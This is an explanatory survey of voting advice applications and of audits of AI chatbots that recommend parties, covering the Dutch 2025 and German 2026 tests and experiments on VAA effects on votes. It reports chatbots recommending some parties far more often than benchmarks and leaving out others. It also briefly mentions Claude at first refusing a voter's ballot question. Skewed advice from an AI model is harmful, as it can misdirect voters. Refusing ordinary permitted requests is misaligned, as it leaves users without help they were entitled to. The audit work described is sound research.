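The designer also has to decide how to show the scores to voters. If the VAA in the example showed each score as a percentage of the best possible score, Party B would be a 0% match under exact agreement and a 75% match under either of the other rules. Under summed differences, A and B tie for second place, so the VAA needs a rule for which to list first. Smartvote broke ties by candidates' last names.

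*Electoral Dioramas* (Fossen and van den Brink, 2015) compares ranked lists with political maps. A list tells users how often they agree with each party on a set of statements. A map places users and parties on axes that supposedly represent deeper ideological differences, so the designer must also decide which differences matter. The EU Profiler, a voting advice application for the 2009 European Parliament election, used one axis for economic left versus right and another for support for European integration. Many parties campaigned on integration, but the Parliament had little formal power over it. Fossen and van den Brink argue that by giving integration its own axis, the designers implicitly recommended that users take it into account.

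Otjes and Louwerse (2014), in *Spatial models in voting advice applications*, found that the makers of these spatial maps gave only very general reasons for their choice of model. Users may not read the results as the makers intended, either. In an online experiment, Bruinsma found that people struggled with some basic tasks on charts common in these applications and interpreted the same chart in different ways.

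Rosema and Louwerse recommend showing a ranked list rather than a single best match. When they cut the scale from 101 points to five, about a quarter of users got a different top party, but the parties' scores on the two scales still correlated at 0.95. The top party often changes because several parties are almost equally close to the user, and a list makes this visible.

### Using a VAA as a benchmark when no rule is neutral

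Better research can fix some design problems, such as confusing wording or a misplaced party, but Fossen and van den Brink argue that others have no technical solution. For example, the statements should cover what is at stake in an election, but parties and voters disagree about what that is. In 2006 a Dutch anarchist collective launched a rival to StemWijzer called Stemijzer, roughly "voting crowbar", with questions on NATO membership and free public transport that the mainstream VAAs had left out. Matching voters to parties by policy is itself a political choice. Wagner and Ruusuvirta point out that this kind of matching mostly leaves out a party's competence and its record in office.

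This makes it harder to judge a chatbot by comparing it with a VAA, because a chatbot that disagrees with the VAA may be weighing things in another defensible way. This is a good objection to any single comparison. For example, the benchmark that Atkinson and Saproza used for Gemini sums importance-weighted differences on three issues, and a version using straight-line distance might have recommended the AfD to a share of respondents above or below 20%. In the 2006 Dutch comparison, a chatbot that agreed with StemWijzer for 43% of users would have agreed with it as often as Kieskompas, a professionally built VAA, did.

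Some advice is still worse than other advice. In the example, a designer could justify recommending A, B or C, but not a Party D at (1, 1, 1, 1), which is as far from the voter as the scale allows on every statement. An auditor can therefore calculate several benchmarks, with different rules, weights and sources of party positions, and report the range. If a chatbot recommends a party to 29% of voters and the benchmarks run from 15% to 30%, the choice of method may explain the chatbot's figure. If they run from 18% to 22%, the choice among those benchmarks can't explain it. The auditor can also look separately at the voters for whom all the benchmarks give the same party. Neither check would reveal a fault that all the benchmarks share.

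So far, theory has done little to narrow the range of acceptable rules. *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* proposes four standards for judging how VAAs make recommendations, and argues that current VAAs do not achieve their stated aims. Another approach is to list the properties a fair rule should have and prove which rules have them. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) says that VAAs are well suited to this kind of analysis but that many questions remain open.

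Since no rule is neutral, people need to know which one a designer has chosen so that they can challenge it. Bruinsma describes how the party GeenPeil objected to the positions StemWijzer had given it before the 2017 Dutch election. After a public argument, StemWijzer removed GeenPeil from the tool at the party's request. Critics of a matching rule can recalculate the results with another one, as Louwerse and Rosema did, and critics of the statements can build a rival tool, as the anarchists did. VAA makers generally accept that their methods should be public and their results reproducible.

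Few ordinary users will check a designer's choices, but a single party or researcher can find a fault in them. Smartvote gave the values of its weights on its "About" page but not beside the questions, so many people who marked an issue as important probably did not know how much difference that made.

A chatbot has no published list of statements, party positions or weights to check. A party that feels unfairly treated can test the chatbot many times and show that the chatbot rarely recommends it, but the party can't show which judgment about its policies was responsible or tell the company what to correct.

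## Testing what a chatbot recommends

Researchers and regulators use audits to measure how often a chatbot recommends each party. They give the chatbot prepared questions or voter profiles, then record and score its answers. Audits are the main source of figures on advice share. A Dutch audit in 2025 and a German one in 2026 both found that chatbots recommended certain parties far more often than a benchmark did. But designing an audit involves as many choices as designing a voting advice application (VAA), and readers can easily draw conclusions from an audit's percentages that the test doesn't support.

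### How to run an audit

The auditor has to decide which voters to imitate. One option is to present a party's answers to a VAA as a voter's views. The right recommendation is then rarely disputed, because a voter who agrees with a party on every statement is closest to that party under any rule that counts agreements or measures distance. But few real voters agree with one party on everything, and using the same number of profiles for each party gives a party with 2% support as much weight as one with 17%.

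Another option is to test the chatbot with the views of real people from an election survey. These profiles have no undisputed right recommendation. But if the survey is representative, the results show how often the chatbot would recommend each party to the electorate, which is much closer to what is needed to estimate its influence.

Some testers ask for a recommendation without giving the chatbot any political views. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes a test in which 47 employees of the Dutch radio station BNR asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok whom to vote for if they wanted the Netherlands to do well. They asked for simple advice and a single party. Testers can't score the answer as right or wrong, because the prompt doesn't include the voter's views. But some voters will ask this way, and the party recommended to them will depend almost entirely on the assistant's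 defaults.

Auditors like neatly worded questions with numbered scales because the answers are easy to score, but real requests are messier. The Los Angeles woman in The Philadelphia Inquirer's report, for instance, sent Claude a photo of a ballot with dozens of local contests. Claude refused her first question but later gave her some advice, so an auditor who sent only that question would have recorded none.

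A party's advice share is a percentage of all requests, including refused ones, because the people who got no recommendation were also seeking advice. If a chatbot declines 40% of requests and names a party in 30% of the rest, that party's advice share is 18%. An auditor who drops the refusals would report 30%.

Results can also depend on how the auditor accesses the model. A programming interface lets the auditor send thousands of questions easily, but it usually leaves out the consumer app's system prompt, web search and stored chats. Testing through the app is slower but closer to what voters see. In either case, the auditor should record the model version, the date, the language and whether search was on, so that others can later tell what the test measured.

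Because a chatbot's output is partly random, the auditor should also submit the same profile more than once to see how stable the advice to one voter is. Adding profiles makes the estimate of each party's share of the recommendations more precise, but it doesn't correct for a badly chosen set of profiles. With 1,500 independently drawn profiles, chance would typically move a share near 50% by no more than 2.5 percentage points either way.

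For survey respondents, the auditor then needs a benchmark, preferably several, because defensible matching rules give different results. The simplest score compares each party's share of the chatbot's recommendations with its share under the benchmark, but this can hide mistakes. A chatbot that recommended the Social Democrats to every Green-leaning voter and the Greens to an equal number of Social Democratic voters would get both totals right. An audit is therefore more informative if it also reports how often the chatbot's recommendations match the benchmark for individual voters, and which parties lose voters to which.

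The Dutch and German auditors made different choices at almost every step.

| | Dutch audit (2025) | German audit (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters | Invented, to match parties' positions | 6,022 survey respondents who had voted |
| Information given | Views on VAA statements | Views on three issues, and their importance |
| Chatbots | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
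| Answer requested | Three best parties | One party |
| Benchmark | The party behind each profile | Distance from expert-coded party positions |

### The Dutch audit

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) released the results of its chatbot test on October 21, 2025, eight days before the general election. Its later report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), says it ran the test after media coverage of people using chatbots for voting advice and getting slanted, arbitrary or wrong answers. Its staff used statements from two voting advice applications (VAAs) to build profiles that matched the positions of different parties. They asked each chatbot for its top three parties for a profile and checked whether the advice fitted the party behind it.

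Press accounts differ on the number of profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* reports 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for the 15 parties. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500. Both figures could be right if the authority built 100 profiles per party from each of the two VAAs, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, making 1,500 from each, but this is only a guess. The discrepancy hardly matters for the results, since even 1,500 profiles are plenty for a finding this lopsided.

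In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV, led by Geert Wilders, or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the press release on the audit, adds that one chatbot did so in more than 80% of cases. If all four answered for the same profiles, the other three must have averaged about half at most. So the choice of assistant made a considerable difference, although the four together leaned towards the same two parties.

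DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) splits the 56% into 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA, apparently rounding both down. The chatbots put the liberal parties D66 and VVD first much less often. They almost never chose the Christian democratic CDA, even for profiles that matched the CDA's views exactly.

The table compares the advice with the last polls, reported in GMA News' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, and with the official result of the October 29 election. The share of profiles is calculated on the assumption that every party had the same number of profiles.

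| Party | Share of profiles | First in the chatbots' advice | Polls before the election | Share of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PVV | 7% | 30% | 20% | 17% |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | 7% | 25% | 16% | 13% |
| D66 | 7% | Much less often | – | 17% |
| CDA | 7% | Almost never | – | 12% |

The chatbots' 56% should be compared with the share of profiles that belonged to the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, not with the 30% of the vote that those parties won. An adviser that identified the party behind every profile would have put one of the two first in 2 cases out of 15, or about 13%. The chatbots did so about four times as often.

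That doesn't mean the chatbots would advise real voters in the same proportions. Suppose they always gave the right answer for PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA profiles. Those profiles would account for 13 points of the 56%. The other 43 points would come from profiles built on the remaining 13 parties, about 49% of which were matched to one of the two parties. If 30% of real voters fit the two parties best and the same rates apply, the chatbots would put one of the two first for about 64% of voters. That would be 34 points too high, instead of 43. This calculation is rough because it treats the other 13 parties alike and assumes that voters' views resemble those of the parties they vote for. A better estimate would require separate recommendation rates for each party's profiles.

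The chatbots mostly matched left-progressive profiles with GroenLinks-PvdA and right-conservative ones with the PVV, a pattern the authority calls a vacuum-cleaner effect. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model predicts likely words, so it may pick a party that seems like a safe choice for one end of the spectrum. He added that chatbots can fail to tell similar parties apart.

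A simple version of this explanation, in which chatbots recommend the parties that have been written about most, doesn't fit all the results. The chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. The CDA, on the other hand, has sat in most Dutch governments since its foundation in 1980, so there must be a great deal of text about it. Outdated information may have played a part here, since the CDA went from 5 of the 150 seats in 2023 to 18 in 2025. NKO's *Veelstemmig*, a report from the Dutch national election study, ranks the 2025 election among the most volatile since the war, so a model with outdated information would have been at a particular disadvantage.

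A great strength of the Dutch audit is its use of voter profiles that exactly match a party's views. If a chatbot recommends another party to a voter with exactly the CDA's views, it is hard to defend the result with the usual argument that the chatbot may weigh issues in another reasonable way. That argument is more plausible for profiles that only resemble a party's position, because several parties may be almost equally close. The 56% also counts only first places, so it doesn't show how often the right party came second or third.

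The authority concludes that people should not use chatbots for voting advice. The audit supports that conclusion for the four chatbots as they were in October 2025, at least for voters close to one of the neglected parties. It is weaker evidence about people with mixed views, and no evidence about whether the chatbots changed votes. Both favoured parties finished about three points below the polls, but this doesn't show that the chatbots' advice had no effect, because too little is known about how many people got it and what they would have done without it.

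The authority repeated the test before the municipal elections of March 2026 and warned that chatbots ignored local parties, according to *voting aid* in NL Times. The technology company Beeble reports on its blog that the new test added Claude and that fewer than 1% of recommendations named a specific local party. Such parties often win a large share of the municipal vote and have no national presence. If the figure is right, chatbots have a more basic problem in local elections than bias toward particular parties, because they can't match voters to parties they leave out.

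### The German audit

Atkinson and Saproza started from voters instead of parties. They used the German Longitudinal Election Study's survey of 7,337 people after the February 2025 federal election and kept the 6,022 who said they had voted. Respondents had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy versus economic growth, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5.

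Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini these numbers in tables of 20 respondents each, along with the wording of the survey questions. They told it to fill in the last column with the one party each person should vote for, without comment. They left out age, education and other personal details so that Gemini would have to work from views and priorities.

As a benchmark, the study used the positions that country experts assigned to seven parties in the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey. It measured a voter's congruence with each party by multiplying the distance between them on each of three issues by the importance the voter gave that issue, adding the results and negating the sum. Zero means perfect agreement.

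Suppose a voter is at 4 on taxes (importance 3), 9 on immigration (importance 5) and 6 on climate (importance 2). Party A, at 5, 7 and 7, is 1, 2 and 1 points away, so its congruence is −(3 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 1), or −15. Party B, at 9, 10 and 9, is closer on immigration but scores −26 overall. If the voter had chosen Party B and Gemini recommended Party A, following the advice would have raised the voter's congruence by 11 points.

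Gemini picked the same party as the benchmark for about 68% of respondents, which is fairly impressive given that the prompt contained no formula and no party positions. Its shares for the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens were also close to the benchmark's.

The AfD received 29% of Gemini's recommendations, compared with 19% or 20% of the benchmark's. That gap amounts to roughly 540 to 600 people, far more than sampling error could explain. The left-wing Die Linke received under 2% of Gemini's recommendations, compared with 5% of the benchmark's.

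Most of the errors stayed within a political camp. The additional AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people for whom the benchmark picked the CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and most of the recommendations that Die Linke lost went to the SPD. The main exception was a sizeable group that Gemini moved from the SPD to the CDU/CSU. In the Dutch result, too, chatbots roughly identified the correct side of the spectrum but recommended one party there too often. In Germany, however, the favoured party on the right was not the biggest one, so a general preference for large parties can't fully explain the pattern.

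Only 15% of the respondents said they had voted for the AfD, which won almost 21% in the election. The survey seems to have included too few AfD voters, or too few who were willing to report their vote. Both Gemini's AfD share and the benchmark's might well be higher in the whole electorate. The comparison between them is more reliable than either figure, because both methods used the same people's answers.

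### Would the German voters have been better off?

Gemini's advice would have improved congruence for just over half of the respondents and reduced it for just over 12%. The rest had already voted for the party it chose. The average gain was 7.84 points, equivalent to being about 1.5 points closer to the chosen party on an issue of the highest importance.

The gains were larger for people who know less about politics. After controlling for the party each person had voted for, Atkinson and Saproza estimate that respondents with the lowest political interest would have gained 43% more than those with the highest, and the least educated 32% more than the most educated. This could be an important benefit, since VAAs mostly don't reach these people.

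Less interested voters gained more because the parties they had voted for were further from their views, not because Gemini gave them better advice. Atkinson and Saproza calculated how far each recommendation fell short of the best available party, and found that this shortfall had no significant relationship with education or interest. Since the advice was about equally good for everyone, a conventional VAA using the same three issues should produce the same pattern, provided that less interested voters used it.

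Counting gains on only three issues is also a problem. By this measure, following the advice would on average have brought voters of Die Linke and the BSW, which split from Die Linke, much closer to their chosen party. But the BSW had campaigned heavily against sending weapons to Ukraine, which was not one of the three issues. A voter who chose the BSW for that reason would be recorded as gaining from a switch to a party that disagrees with them about the weapons. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that dozens of other considerations, including ones unrelated to policy, could matter to these voters.

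The congruence measure and the benchmark also use the same formula, so Gemini could equal the benchmark but never beat it, even if it used relevant information that was missing from the experts' positions. The 32% of cases in which it chose another party are mistakes only if the formula is right.

### What could have gone wrong in the German test

Atkinson and Saproza ran the entire test twice. The second time, Gemini recommended the same party to 85% of respondents, so about one voter in seven would have received different advice by asking again. The parties' overall shares barely changed, and agreement with the benchmark was 67%. Random variation may therefore explain some individual mismatches, but it doesn't explain the surplus for the AfD.

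The effect of batching is harder to assess. Atkinson and Saproza put 20 people in each table because separate requests would have taken too long. Real voters ask individually, but a model that sees 20 voters together might compare them with one another, spread its recommendations around or apply one shortcut to the whole table. Rerunning the test with the same kind of tables would not reveal this problem. Sending a few hundred of the respondents individually would show whether batching changes the recommendations.

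The description of the method is also unclear in two places. Atkinson and Saproza mention 354 files of 20 respondents each, but the total of 7,080 matches neither the full survey nor the 6,022 voters. They also list the party each person voted for among the columns kept before the data went into files, although they write elsewhere that Gemini received only preferences and priorities. If the votes had been visible, Gemini could have copied them, but it evidently didn't do so often, because it matched the actual vote for only a little over a third of respondents.

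The biggest limitation is that the study tested only one model, a preview version. The results do not show that ChatGPT, which has far more users, favours the AfD. Real users also write sentences instead of filling in 11-point scales, and they often get an explanation, a caveat or several suggestions. Forcing the model to name a single party hides cases where it would have called two parties about equally good.

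Atkinson and Saproza suggest several possible causes for the AfD's surplus besides its prominence in the training data. Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would push voters who want less immigration towards the AfD. It may favour parties that take a strong stand in the voter's direction, as voters themselves do according to the directional theory of voting, or it may apply its own weights to the issues. They also cite research by Batzner and colleagues in which language models struggled to reproduce German parties' answers to the Wahl-O-Mat.

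Researchers could test at least the first of these explanations by asking Gemini to place the seven parties on the same three scales, then rerunning the benchmark with Gemini's placements instead of the experts'. If the AfD's share rose from about 20% to 29%, the cause would be Gemini's placement of the parties. If it stayed at 20%, the cause would more likely be the way Gemini combines the issues.

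### Why a model's own politics may not predict its advice

In much of the research on political bias, researchers ask a model whether it agrees with political statements rather than asking it for voting advice. They then work out which parties its answers resemble, as Ceron and colleagues did with statements from European voting advice applications. These tests are easy to repeat and allow comparisons between many models.

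Test results depend on the questions. A 2026 Swiss study found that nine models leaned left on questionnaires but were centrist on referendums. Questionnaire statements tend to be short and general, while a referendum is a yes-or-no vote on a specific proposal, and a model can answer in favor of an aim but against a particular proposal to achieve it.

In another benchmark from 2026, the model takes a position on motions that a parliament has already voted on, so researchers can compare its positions with how parties voted and not just with what they promised. But parties sometimes vote against a motion they agree with to keep a coalition together, and the model's training data may include the results of the vote.

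None of these methods measures advice share. When voters supply their own views, the model can answer without drawing on its opinion of those views. The answer depends more on where the model places the parties, how it weighs the issues and which parties it recalls. The German audit found too few recommendations for Die Linke and too many for the AfD, the opposite of what we would expect if a left-leaning model simply nudged everyone to the left. No one tested whether Gemini 3 Flash leans left, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason not to convert a lean score into a number of votes.

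Atkinson and Saproza cite a study of a different task, predicting how people vote. Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz gave GPT-3.5, a much older model, information about Germans' social groups, left–right position and party identification, and asked how they had voted in 2017. GPT-3.5 overestimated support for the Greens and Die Linke. The contrast with Gemini could come from the model, the task, the information supplied or the eight years between the elections.

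A model's own lean probably matters more when voters ask an open question, as the BNR employees did. With no views to match, the model has to apply its own standard of what counts as a country doing well. Its lean may also matter when people ask about an issue before they have made up their minds, because the model's description could shape the views they later ask it to match.

### Language, user and date

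In the Swiss study, the consistency of the models' own answers across languages ranged from 50% to 98%. Two voters with the same opinions might therefore get different answers on the same issue if they ask in different languages. But a model could answer a few statements differently in French and German and still recommend the same party. To test whether language affects the recommendation, an auditor would have to translate a set of voter profiles and count how often the recommended party changed.

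Information about the user can also change a model's answers. Atkinson and Saproza point out that most people will ask for voting advice from an existing account, so earlier conversations may affect the answers. To avoid this, auditors usually start with a blank conversation, which is good for isolating the default but may be a poor guide to the advice a long-standing user gets.

Auditors can test pairs of profiles that state the same political views but differ in one other detail, such as the user's age, region or job. If the recommended party changes, the model has drawn a political conclusion from something the user didn't offer as a reason. That can be reasonable, since a farmer may well care about farm policy without mentioning it. It is a bigger problem when the model relies on a stereotype that contradicts what the user has written.

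The largest test of changes over time comes from the 2024 US presidential campaign. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put the same large set of questions to a dozen models almost daily from July to November and collected about 16 million answers. They also varied what they told the models about the user. Repeating the questions let them see whether answers shifted as the campaign went on and as companies updated their models, which the Dutch and German audits could not do.

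The models from 2024 are long obsolete, so their answers are now mainly of historical interest, but the study's design is still useful. An audit from the start of a campaign may no longer describe the assistant that people use in the final week, because the company may have since replaced the model, changed its instructions or connected it to new sources. The researchers chose the questions and voters didn't receive the sixteen million answers, so the study can't show how often real people ask each question.

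### From an audit to the effect of a default

In the German audit, the AfD's advice share among respondents would have been 9 or 10 points lower if Google had made Gemini follow the expert benchmark by default. It would have been 29 points lower if Gemini had been made to refuse every request, because nobody would have received a recommendation.

Auditors can also test some alternatives directly by sending the same profiles with web search on and off, or by using a programming interface to try different system prompts. Comparing the recommendations shows the effect of that one setting, at least outside the company's own app. Outsiders can't test changes in training unless the company provides versions of the model from before and after.

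## How far voting advice applications move votes

An audit can show that a default gives a party ten more recommendations per hundred advice-seekers, but not how many of those people will vote for that party because of the advice. Most of the evidence on this follow rate comes from voting advice applications (VAAs). Surveys suggested that VAAs were very influential, but most randomised experiments then found no effect on votes. The best recent experiments, which recorded the advice each voter received, suggest that a few users in every hundred vote differently because of the advice, mostly those who had been undecided.

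### Why users and non-users can't simply be compared

In surveys on the Swiss federal elections of 2007, 2011 and 2015, users of the voting advice application smartvote reported turnout 16.9 percentage points higher than non-users did. Benesch, Heim and colleagues, who report this gap in *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?*, give strong reasons to think that smartvote didn't cause it. When Swiss cantons introduced smartvote for their own elections, turnout rose by 0.06 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Like other voting advice applications, smartvote attracts people interested in politics, who usually vote anyway.

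Studies of vote choice have the same problem, though it is less obvious. A voter who is fed up with her usual party may open a VAA to look for a different party. If she then switches, a survey records her as a VAA user who changed party, although she might well have switched without the tool.

Researchers have tried several corrections. Some compare users with non-users of the same age, education and political interest, but this doesn't remove differences that the survey didn't ask about. Others interview the same people before and after the campaign, which removes the influence of stable traits, but not of doubts that grow during the campaign and lead a voter both to use a VAA and to switch parties. A third approach uses an instrument, something that makes people more likely to use a VAA but has no other effect on how they vote. Some VAA studies used gender or left–right position as the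 instrument. Germann, Mendez and Gemenis (2023), in *Do voting advice applications affect party preferences?*, object that these are unlikely to meet this condition, and it is hard to believe that left–right position affects votes only through VAA use.

### What an odds ratio of 1.44 means

Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz combined 55 effects from 22 studies with 73,673 participants. Twenty-one of these effects concern vote choice, which the studies nearly always measured by whether people changed party. The overall odds ratio for vote choice was 1.44 (95% interval 1.16 to 1.78).

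Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 20 of 100 non-users change party, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.44 means the odds for users are 0.36, which corresponds to about 26 of 100 users changing party. The result therefore means about six more switchers per hundred people, if 20% is the right starting point. It doesn't mean that 44% of users follow the advice, or that users switch 44% more often.

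The average also conceals large differences between research designs. In the table, the last column applies each odds ratio to the same 20%.

| Design | Effects on vote choice | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Users who switch, if 20% of non-users do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same people interviewed before and after | 14 | 1.49 (1.39–1.62) | 27% |
| Matching and selection models | 2 | 1.95 (1.72–2.23) | 33% |
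| Randomised experiments | 5 | 1.04 (0.87–1.25) | 21% |
| All | 21 | 1.44 (1.16–1.78) | 26% |

The preprint's results section and appendix both give experimental odds ratios of 1.04 for vote choice and 1.24 for turnout, neither significantly different from 1. The introduction gives 1.24 for vote choice, but this seems to be a mix-up of the two odds ratios, because the interval listed with it runs from 0.87 to 1.25, which would put the estimate almost at the top.

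In the example where 20% of users would switch without a VAA, the combined interval from the five experiments puts the share who would switch after using one between 18% and 24%. The experiments are therefore compatible with anything from two fewer switchers per hundred users to four more. They make the larger survey estimates look implausible, but they don't show that VAAs have no effect.

The pooled odds ratio of 1.44 mainly reflects studies based on repeated interviews. Two such publications, each covering several elections, supply 89% of the weight, while the five experiments supply about 6%. Most of the 21 effects compare a person's vote with their vote at the previous election, so someone who gave up on a party three years before opening the voting advice application still counts as a switcher. In the five cases where researchers measured change within the campaign, the odds ratio was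 about 1.2 and not statistically significant, though these cases probably overlap with the experiments.

Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz also suggest checking whether the estimates for VAAs are plausible by comparing them with those for door-to-door canvassing. Experiments find that canvassing by volunteers raises turnout among the people they reach by 0.8 percentage points in Europe and 2.5 in the United States. Some survey-based studies imply that VAAs, which take a few minutes to use on a website, raise the turnout of a whole electorate by 4 to 7 points.

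### Encouragement experiments and the people who don't comply

In an encouragement experiment, researchers urge a randomly chosen group of participants to use a VAA, sometimes offering money, and later ask all participants how they voted. Because the invitations are random, the invited and uninvited groups should otherwise be alike. But some people ignore the invitation, and others use a VAA without being invited.

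The experiment least able to detect an effect is *Impact of Personalized Information on Vote Intention*, a Swiss study from 2011, because most people in both of its groups used smartvote. Of the people the researchers urged to use it, 83% did, but so did 69% of the others. If using smartvote moved 5% of users' votes to the recommended party, the groups would differ by only 5% of the 14-point gap in use, or 0.7 points, which is too small for a survey of about 1,800 people to detect.

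The next table repeats the calculation for three other experiments.

| Experiment | Used the VAA after urging | Used it without urging | Difference between groups if use moves 5% of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland 2011 | 83% | 69% | 0.7 points |
| Germany 2017 | 65% | 29% | 1.8 points |
| Germany, Italy and France 2024 | about 40% | almost none | 2.0 points |
| United Kingdom 2024 | 99.7% | up to 17% | 4.1 points |

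Researchers can correct for non-compliance by dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in their rates of VAA use. This gives the effect on people who used the VAA only because someone urged them to. The division enlarges both the effect and its random error, about sevenfold in the Swiss case. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz list the corrected Swiss estimate as a 7-point fall in vote switching with a standard error of 8 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about 9.

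The German experiment, *Do online voter guides empower citizens?* (2020), had over 1,000 participants and a larger difference in tool use between its groups. Its corrected estimate was a rise of 5 points, with an interval from about −9 to +19. The published conclusion is that the tool did not affect turnout or vote choice, and that its real benefit was better knowledge of where parties stand. The finding on knowledge is fairly solid, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the tool affected votes.

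These results also may not apply to the millions of people who use VAAs without being asked. Someone who uses a VAA only after a researcher asks may care less about the result than someone who looked for it, or may pay more attention because they are being paid.

### Why vote switching is a poor measure

Most encouragement studies had another weakness, which better compliance would not have fixed. The researchers usually didn't know which party the VAA had recommended to each person, so they counted how many people changed party. That count leaves out anyone the advice persuaded to stay with their party.

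Suppose 180 of 1,000 voters would switch parties during a campaign without any advice. A voting advice application tells 30 of them that their current party is their best match, and they stay with it. It also persuades 30 voters who would have stayed with their party to switch to one that suits them better. The advice has decided 60 votes, a follow rate of 6%, but an experiment that counted switchers would show no effect because there are still 180 of them.

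This kind of confirmation is probably common. In the Swiss experiment, smartvote strengthened people's intention to vote for the party they already preferred, and also increased the number of parties they considered. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Jensen and colleagues that tracked how a representative sample of Danes used a VAA. Most concentrated on their preferred party, though many also explored alternatives, especially if they were undecided.

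To measure the follow rate, researchers need to know what the tool recommended to each user and what it would have recommended to each person in the control group. They can then test whether people who saw the advice were more likely than the control group to vote for their top-ranked party.

### The 2024 UK election

Germann and colleagues solved both problems in an experiment before the UK general election of July 2024. They surveyed 3,350 British voters, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, between 9 and 13 days before the election. Half had to visit a VAA called WhoGetsMyVote, answer 25 policy questions and look at a ranking of the parties. To finish the survey and get paid, they needed a code that appeared after 30 seconds on the results page, and almost everyone complied.

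The control group answered the same 25 questions inside the survey but saw no ranking, so the researchers could work out which party the VAA would have ranked first for each member. They surveyed both groups immediately, about three days later and after the election, and very few people dropped out.

The table shows how much more favourable the VAA users were than the control group towards the party that came first in their ranking.

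| | Right after use | Three days later | After the election |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How close the party seems on policy (0 to 10) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Likelihood of ever voting for it (0 to 10) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Voting for it (percentage points) | +3.7 | +3.0 | +1.6 |

Every figure in the first two rows is statistically significant. For votes, the first two figures measure intentions and the last measures how people said they had voted. That last figure, 1.6 points, is not significant. Its reported p-value of 0.14 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to +3.7 points, so the effect on actual votes could have been zero or as large as the effect on intentions immediately after use.

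Users thought much better of the top-ranked party's policies and somewhat better of the party itself, but only a few changed their vote. This seems reasonable, since voters also care about leaders, competence and a party's chance of winning. Only the top-ranked party gained intended votes, although users also came to see the second-ranked party as closer to them on policy.

Nearly all the effect on actual votes came from people who had no clear voting intention beforehand. Using the VAA raised their probability of voting for the top-ranked party by 6.7 percentage points, but made practically no difference among decided voters. These results fit the overall effect of 1.6 points if about a quarter of participants were undecided. The estimate for undecided voters barely excludes zero, and the researchers examined several subgroups. But they had registered the hypothesis in advance, and one would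 expect undecided voters to be easier to influence than decided ones. People who identified with a party, however, revised their opinions of the parties as much as everyone else did.

Britain's electoral system probably reduced the effect. Only one candidate can win each constituency, so a voter whose best match is a small party may still vote for a larger one to keep another party out. About 14% of the participants said they had voted tactically. When Germann and colleagues replaced those people's votes with the party they would have preferred, the effect nearly doubled to 3.0 points and became significant. This is only a rough guide to the effect under proportional representation, where most of the popular VAAs operate, because British voters answering a hypothetical question may not behave like Dutch or Danish voters at the polls.

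The researchers found no significant effect on turnout in any round. When they repeated the older kind of analysis on their own data, they also found no effect on vote switching, even among undecided voters, because that analysis ignored the advice. Most earlier encouragement studies analysed their data this way, so we should be more doubtful of their null results.

### Asking users before or after they see their result

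Timing experiments study members of the public who are already using a VAA, rather than paid participants who must stay on a results page and are not typical users. Researchers randomly assign users to report how likely they are to vote for each party either before or after seeing their result. Any systematic difference between the two groups must come from seeing the advice. The researchers also know exactly what advice each user received.

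Germann, Mendez and Gemenis ran six such experiments in 2019: one each in Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Spain and the UK before the European Parliament elections, and another in the UK before the December general election. Many users leave as soon as they see their result, so questions asked after that reach only the more patient ones. To keep the groups comparable, the researchers showed everyone a pop-up window on the results page, with the control group's asking about something else. They analysed only the 20% to 44% of users who answered it, nearly 49,000 in total.

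In all six, showing users that a party was a good match raised their stated likelihood of voting for it by 0.25 to 0.5 points on the scale from 0 to 10, and showing them a bad match generally lowered it by a similar amount. In some but not all of the countries, the effects were stronger for undecided users and for those with little interest in politics.

These are changes in sympathy, not votes. In the UK panel, an immediate rise of 0.6 on the same scale came with a 3.7-point rise in voting intentions. If that ratio holds elsewhere, a rise of 0.25 to 0.5 would correspond to 1.5 to 3 points, before any fading. A timing experiment can't measure how much the effect fades, because the control group sees its own advice moments later.

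In 2024 Germann and colleagues ran a timing experiment in the public version of WhoGetsMyVote during their panel study. Among about 29,000 real users, the likelihood of voting for the top-ranked party rose by about half as much as among the paid participants. Differences in age, education, political interest and indecision explained little of this gap. The most likely reason is that people on Prolific read more carefully, particularly when payment depends on finishing. Estimates from paid panels may therefore be up to double the effect on ordinary users.

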